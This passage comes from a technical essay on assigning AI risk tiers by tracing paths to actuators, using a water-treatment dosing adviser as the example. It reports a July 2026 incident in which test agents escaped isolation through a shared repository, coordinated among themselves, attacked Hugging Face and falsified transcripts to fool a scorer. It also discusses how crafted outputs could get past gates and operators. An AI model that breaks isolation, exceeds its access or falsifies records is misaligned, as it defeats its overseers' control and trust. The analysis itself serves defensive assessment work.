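0.12 × 0.01 + (0.88 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, about 13 times as much. The second limiter is still worth having, since it cuts the path's rate from 0.11 events a year to about 0.014. A third would add very little in this model, because nearly all the remaining failures have a shared cause. Guidance from IGEM, a British professional body for gas engineers, restricts the basic model to pairs and describes the values for larger groups as conjecture.

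An assessor should not apply values measured on valves and detectors directly to software, because two copies of a program that read the same wrong limit will make the same mistake every time, whereas valves corrode at different rates. Even for physical equipment, Hauge and colleagues found large differences between installations. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also warns that uncertainty in its models can lead to overestimates of common-cause failure and affect its decisions. The assessor should therefore look for specific shared causes, such as a database, a sensor, a base model or a maintenance team, before choosing a general figure for β.

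Finding the shared cause also helps the plant choose a better gate. If the limits are corrupt, adding a second limiter that reads the same limits would leave the rate at 5.5 events a year. Adding a crude cut-off with its own sensor, which missed 20% of harmful doses for reasons unrelated to the limits, would reduce it to 1.1. Dung and Mai similarly argue that AI safety research should often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even if each is less reliable. Moving the limits to a store that the adviser cannot write to would return the rate to 0.11 without adding a gate.

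Adding a gate can also weaken the existing ones. If the plant added a program that caught half of the dangerous recommendations, operators might relax and pass 60% of the rest instead of 30%. The program and the operators together would then let through 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, the same share the operators let through alone.

Figures from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* show that combining AI checkers from different model families can help very little. By one method, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. The assessor should measure how often both checkers miss the same error, because checkers with weakly correlated errors can still each have a high miss rate.

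The severity of an accident may also depend on whether the gates are working. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car whose tracking of other vehicles affects both its ability to avoid a collision and the injuries if one occurs. At the plant, heavy rain could make a wrong dose more dangerous while also keeping operators too busy to check it. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average harm would then understate the risk.

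### A table of tiers

The table below sets a tier from the expected number of harmful events a year and the severity of each event, using the four severity levels of the Pentagon's software matrix. Its boundaries are only an example:

| Harmful events a year | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None possible, because the output cannot influence the actuator | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest |
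| Below 0.01 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 0.01 to 1 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Above 1, or unknown | High | High | Medium | Low |

The first row requires a proof of noninterference or a complete map with no path, so a very low rate is not enough. The catastrophic column starts at medium because simply multiplying probability by severity can give an extreme but unlikely harm a minimal rating, which Gasiola and colleagues call a blind spot. They read the EU's AI Act as putting severity first and probability second.

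Each organisation will need its own boundaries and should fix them before anyone estimates a rate, so that nobody can move a boundary to suit a system. Gas engineers already set lower target frequencies for more serious outcomes. IGEM's guidance sets the target frequency for a nuisance such as an odour at one-tenth of its target for a trivial release on site.

Each tier also needs a list of required work. For example, a low tier might require a current map and a basic test of each gate, a medium tier might add trials with real operators, and a high tier might add an outside review and tests for shared causes. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for US military software, allows a programme to adapt such a list only if both the buyer and the developer approve. An organisation could apply the same rule to AI tiers so that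 a developer cannot reduce the work on its own.

The assessor then rates each path separately. Suppose the plant's engineers rate a serious dosing accident as critical. The adviser also writes a demand forecast every hour, and one forecast in 1,000 would lead the set-point program to request a dangerous dose. No operator checks those requests, and the limiter misses 1% of them.

| Adviser's path to the pump | Harmful events a year | Tier |
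|---|---|---|
| Through the operator and the limiter | 0.11 | Medium |
| Through the set-point program and the limiter | 0.09 | Medium |
| Through the training records and the replacement controller | Unknown | High |
| Through the limiter's stored limits | 5.5, counting only requests from operators | High |

The worst path sets the tier, so the adviser's tier is high. Averaging across the paths would let the plant lower the tier by adding harmless paths, without making any existing path safer.

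The table also shows what the plant would have to change. Moving the limits out of the adviser's reach would remove the last path. If the plant also delayed installing the replacement controller until the engineers had compared it with one trained without the adviser's records, the two remaining paths would both be medium.

The assessor should also add up the rates of paths that can cause the same harm. The two medium paths total 0.20 events a year, which is still medium. Twenty paths with 0.1 events a year each would total two a year, and the system's tier would be high even though each path was medium.

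### How uncertainty changes the tier

The figure of 0.11 depends on three estimates, and small tests leave a lot of doubt about each. The table gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each estimate after a small round of tests and a large one:

| Quantity | Small tests | Upper limit | Large tests | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations | 2 of 2,000 | 0.36% | 20 of 20,000 | 0.15% |
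| Dangerous recommendations that operators pass | 30 of 100 | 40% | 300 of 1,000 | 33% |
| Dangerous requests that the limiter misses | 1 of 100 | 5.4% | 100 of 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Harmful events a year | 0.11 | 2.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Both rounds give the same best estimate of 0.11 events a year, but the small tests cannot rule out a rate above one. If the plant sets tiers by the upper estimate, the path through the operator is in the high tier after the small tests and the medium tier after the large ones. Multiplying the three upper limits gives a stricter limit than a 95% limit on the final rate, because all three estimates are unlikely to be so far off in the same direction. A simulation that varied all three together would give a more accurate limit.

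Using the upper estimate gives the developer a reason to run more tests. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if people assign zero probability to harms they have not observed, a provider benefits from collecting little data. With the upper estimate, collecting little data leads to a higher tier. But small organisations will find large tests hard to afford, so some of their systems will stay in a tier that is too high.

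Confidence intervals cover only the causes included in the calculation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an accident at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, where an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel in September 2008. The flow was well above that of the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. At the water plant, the small tests could have understated the rate by a factor of about 26, while leaving out the path to the stored limits would have understated it by a factor of 50. An assessor with a limited budget may therefore learn more from a second search for paths than from another thousand trials of the limiter.

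### Outputs chosen to do harm

These rates describe ordinary mistakes, but an attacker would choose the output most likely to get through. The limiter's 1% is an average over the dangerous requests that reach it in normal use. Someone who controlled the adviser could wait for a day when the water was unusual, then recommend a dose that was dangerous that day but within the limits, so the limiter would always pass it. They could also add a convincing explanation for the operator. If the explanation persuaded 80% of operators, the chance of success would be 0.8, compared with 0.003 for an ordinary dangerous recommendation.

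An attacker who could not find the weakest point could still keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.003 chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 26% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would have about a 95% chance. Operators might notice so many bad recommendations, but the plant's managers should test whether they do before relying on it.

When someone may be choosing the outputs, the assessor should replace the average with the worst case:

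max P(H | do(Y = y), X = x)

taken over every output y and every condition x that could occur. Testers can only approximate this by searching for outputs that get through, so failing to find one does not establish a low value.

A path open to deliberate misuse therefore needs a second rating. The assessor treats its rate as unknown, which puts it in the bottom row of the tier table, and asks how severe a harm the gates would still permit. The path then gets the higher of its two tiers. Average reviewer performance cannot lower the second rating, but a hard limit can. If the plant set the limits from a separate sensor that the adviser could not affect, and engineers proved that no permitted sequence of doses could do more than marginal harm, the second rating would be medium. Without that proof, it would be high.

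The second rating should apply only where outsiders can influence what the system reads, where someone could tamper with the system, or where the developer cannot rule out that the model would choose outputs to get past the gates. If it applied to every path, every path would be in the bottom row and the rates would be pointless. Ordinary error rates may be enough for a simple forecasting program that reads only the plant's own protected sensors, but an agent that reads outside email needs both ratings.

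## Accounting for capable systems and changing connections

Assessors who set a tier by reach assume that the AI system will use only the paths they have mapped. A capable agent may find a path they missed, or create one by exploiting a software flaw, persuading someone to give it more access or working with other agents. This is the most serious objection to tiering by reach, and an incident in July 2026 shows that it applies in practice.

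### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and OpenAI (2026) says the test environment gave them no direct internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated on behalf of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

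The agents all installed software from the same internal repository. It did not keep its users' activity separate, and the agents used it to leave messages for one another. According to OpenAI, they reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the repository.

Better mapping could have revealed the path between the agents. Even without knowing anything about the models, an assessor who treated the repository as a shared store would have mapped a path from every agent that could write to it to every agent that could read from it. Keeping 1,200 agents apart means separating about 720,000 pairs, and the repository could connect them all. The route to the internet was different because it depended on an unknown flaw and on agents able to find it.

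Large numbers of agents make such a discovery more likely. Suppose each of 20,000 agents independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a usable flaw. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the agents can communicate, all of them can use what one discovers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Testing one agent alone would therefore have understated what the group could do.

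The agents also interfered with the evidence a reviewer might use. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests, mostly meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Still, anyone using those transcripts as a gate would have needed to map how the agents could affect them.

Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, attributes only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it names. The task was hacking, and many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. A water plant's chatbot would face different pressures. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards and relied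 heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

The problem extends beyond one test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can exploit weaknesses "across multiple computer systems".

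### Capability and affordances

In 2023 Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, proposed that scrutiny should depend on both a system's capabilities and its affordances. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's surroundings offer, such as internet access, a software tool or a person who reads its output. They distinguish three kinds of capability:

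- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do with any affordances at all.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances it might gain later.

For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find an online calculator. Six-digit addition is then a reachable capability, though not a contextual one.

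The difference can be written as a repeated calculation. Let A₀ be the affordances a system starts with, and let G(A) be any new ones it could gain by using a set A. Then

A₁ = A₀ ∪ G(A₀), A₂ = A₁ ∪ G(A₁), and so on

until a round adds nothing. An ordinary path map covers only A₀. In the OpenAI test, A₀ included the software repository. Using it, the agents gained contact with one another and access to the internet, and from there they reached Hugging Face's servers. The original map is sufficient only if G(A₀) adds nothing.

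A highly capable system can be dangerous even if it has few affordances. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system that can communicate only with researchers, through a single terminal. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to give it internet access. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend more auditing when either capability or affordances increase.

An assessor who tiers systems by reach can account for this by asking what would happen if a barrier failed. Suppose a maintenance agent can write and run code on a water plant's office network, and a firewall separates that network from the dosing controls. The map shows no path from the agent to the pump. The assessor deletes the firewall from the map, connects the two networks and searches again for a path. If one appears, the assessor treats the agent's rate of harm as unknown. Because a dosing accident would be critical,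 an unknown rate puts the agent in the high tier.

If no single failure opens a path to the pump, a lower tier is defensible, but not the lowest, because a capable agent may get past several barriers one after another, especially if they share a weakness. The assessor should also test the people who can change the agent's access, since one of them could open the firewall even if no software fails.

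The main drawback of this repair is that the assessor now needs to know what the system can do, a requirement that tiering by reach was supposed to avoid. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can prove that a system has a capability but not that it lacks one. An assessor who accepts this will place many general-purpose agents in the high tier, including some that would never have tried to get past a firewall.

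Studying agents' behaviour in depth is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits during six days at OpenAI investigating one very large incident. A routine capability test should cost much less, but few water utilities could carry out a similar investigation. Sharkey and colleagues deliberately put safety ahead of cost and focus on extreme risks from general-purpose AI, so their framework does not show that a small forecasting program needs the same treatment.

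### Where a fixed map is enough

For many narrow systems, G(A₀) adds nothing. One example is a program with fixed parameters that receives temperature and flow readings and produces one demand forecast an hour. It cannot write code, ask for an account or persuade an operator. Its forecasts may be wrong, and the set-point program may act on them, but the map already includes both possibilities.

Barrett and colleagues say that traditional hazard analysis has worked particularly well for systems that behave mostly deterministically and do not learn or develop new capabilities. They say this to explain why many AI systems need other methods, but the forecasting program still fits the description. Checking its accounts, the stores it writes to and the programs that read them takes much less work than trying to establish everything a general-purpose model can do.

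Physical separation can keep the machine paths from changing, even for a capable model. If a computer has no cable or wireless connection to the plant, the model cannot exploit a flaw in the plant's software over a network. An engineer can inspect the equipment to confirm that there is no connection. But the human paths remain, because an operator may act on what the screen displays or carry a file to another computer.

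A rule against connecting the two networks does not physically separate them. The US Department of Defense's rules for rating accidents allow the probability level "eliminated" only when a hazard is no longer present, which training and warnings cannot achieve. Likewise, a promise by staff not to connect an AI system should not qualify it for the lowest tier.

Developers can also make a capable model behave more like a narrow one by restricting its output. If the model can send only one of four fixed choices out of its computer, it has little opportunity to gain new affordances, however clever it is. This restriction makes the map more reliable, but the model can still pick the most harmful choice.

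### Changes that require a new assessment

Even a narrow system's map becomes wrong when someone changes what surrounds it. The following events should lead to a new assessment:

| Event | Example at the water plant | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The adviser can now send email | Every path from the new tool |
| New reader of an output | A maintenance program starts reading the forecasts | Paths from that program to actuators |
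| New model, prompt or document store | The vendor replaces the adviser's model | Capabilities, error rates and gates |
| Changed use | Supervisors start setting doses from the weekly report | The list of actuators and the severity of harm |
| Wider use | Twenty plants adopt the adviser | The yearly rate of harm and shared services |
| Changed gate | Engineers raise the maximum dose | What the gate still stops |
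| Combined systems | The adviser and the blending system start exchanging data | The tier of every system involved |
| Accident, near miss or odd behaviour | An agent uses an account that nobody gave it | The whole map, before the agent resumes work |

Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances, including how widely people use the system. They count prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system because both can alter its capabilities without changing the model. A plant that gave an agent a manual on bypassing the plant's controllers would therefore need to reassess the agent, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

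Under the 2012 text of the Department of Defense's system safety standard, engineers should re-evaluate all the software control categories when older software functions become part of a larger group of systems. They should examine both what the functions do and how the systems physically connect, looking for any influence on accidents involving the whole group. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is a later edition, so a programme should check its wording before applying the rule.

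The department also tells programmes to watch for changes in users, interfaces, hardware, software and missions once a system is in use. It suggests including risk managers in configuration control, the process for approving changes. The plant should likewise require teams to notify the assessor when they connect a program to a shared store.

The EU's AI Act covers some of these changes in Article 25. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes another company the legal provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

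1. The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in use.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Giving a system a new name does not by itself change any path to the pump, so it need not change the tier, but it does change who must keep the assessment up to date. Changing the system's purpose can change both the tier and who has that responsibility. If the plant bought a general-purpose model for writing reports and then made it a safety component, the plant could become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

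Article 25 is too narrow to be the complete list of triggers. A program that starts reading old forecasts can open a path to the pump without anyone changing the adviser or its intended purpose. Assessors need to treat the new connection itself as a trigger, whatever its legal effect.

The July incident also shows why odd behaviour belongs on the list. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a model first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If OpenAI had reassessed the isolation after the June event, it would have had about two weeks to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

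Because a full assessment after every software update would be impractical, the plant could update the map and repeat the search automatically after each change, then retest only the affected gates and people. A new model version needs more testing, because its capabilities can change while the map stays the same. Setting assessments to expire after a fixed period, such as one year, would also catch gradual changes that nobody reported.

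### Splitting systems to avoid a tier

Some critics think updating the categories will not be enough. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that risk categories assume systems have clear boundaries, while companies keep combining and repurposing those systems. A model rated low-risk on its own can contribute to serious harm once it is used in a larger decision process. Companies also respond to the categories, and may divide a high-risk system into parts that each fall below the threshold.

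He illustrates this with rules against discrimination in areas such as hiring. A company splits one regulated system into a filter, a recommendation model, a human decision and a later review. Each part passes its own audit, but the filter determines which applicants the reviewer sees. He thinks finer risk categories would not fix this, because the discrimination arises from how the parts work together.

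The OpenAI incident is good evidence for this critique's claim that a group can do harm that an assessment of its individual members would miss. The claim about deliberate splitting is harder to establish. Paz offers the hiring example as an illustration rather than a case study, although he also says it reflects a pattern people have observed repeatedly.

In a companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) says that firms divide systems into modules to avoid thresholds. The work he cites is from 2021, so it cannot show how firms responded to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. He also acknowledges that AI governance largely lacks the detailed data available in education, where he developed his methods. Many of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to judge how companies will respond to them. Companies have an obvious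 incentive to split systems, but these papers do not establish how often they do it.

Tiering by reach is less vulnerable to splitting than tiering by product if the assessor starts from the actuator. Suppose the adviser's vendor divides it into three programs, one to read the sensors, one to calculate a dose and one to write the recommendation. An assessor who traces backward from the pump still finds all three. Paz recommends mapping interactions instead of assigning fixed categories, and a path map already includes much of that mapping.

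The assessor also has to add up the rates of all the systems that can cause the same accident, just as with several paths from one system. Splitting a high-tier system into a dozen services that would each be medium-tier on their own therefore leaves them all in the high tier.

The law can close part of the gap too, through the European Commission's draft rule on systems that jointly influence a decision.

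A plant can legitimately redesign a system to lower its tier. For example, moving the dose limits to a store that the adviser cannot write to removes a real path, so the tier falls. The path remains if the plant only gives the adviser's database connection to a separate program that copies whatever the adviser writes. The assessor can tell these cases apart by repeating the search and the gate tests after the redesign.

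Splitting is harder to detect when the parts belong to different companies. Article 25 requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly prohibited changing its system into a high-risk one. A plant that made the change despite such a prohibition could become legally responsible for a system it cannot fully examine. The plant should secure the documents and testing rights in the purchase contract, or treat any path through the system as having an unknown rate of harm.
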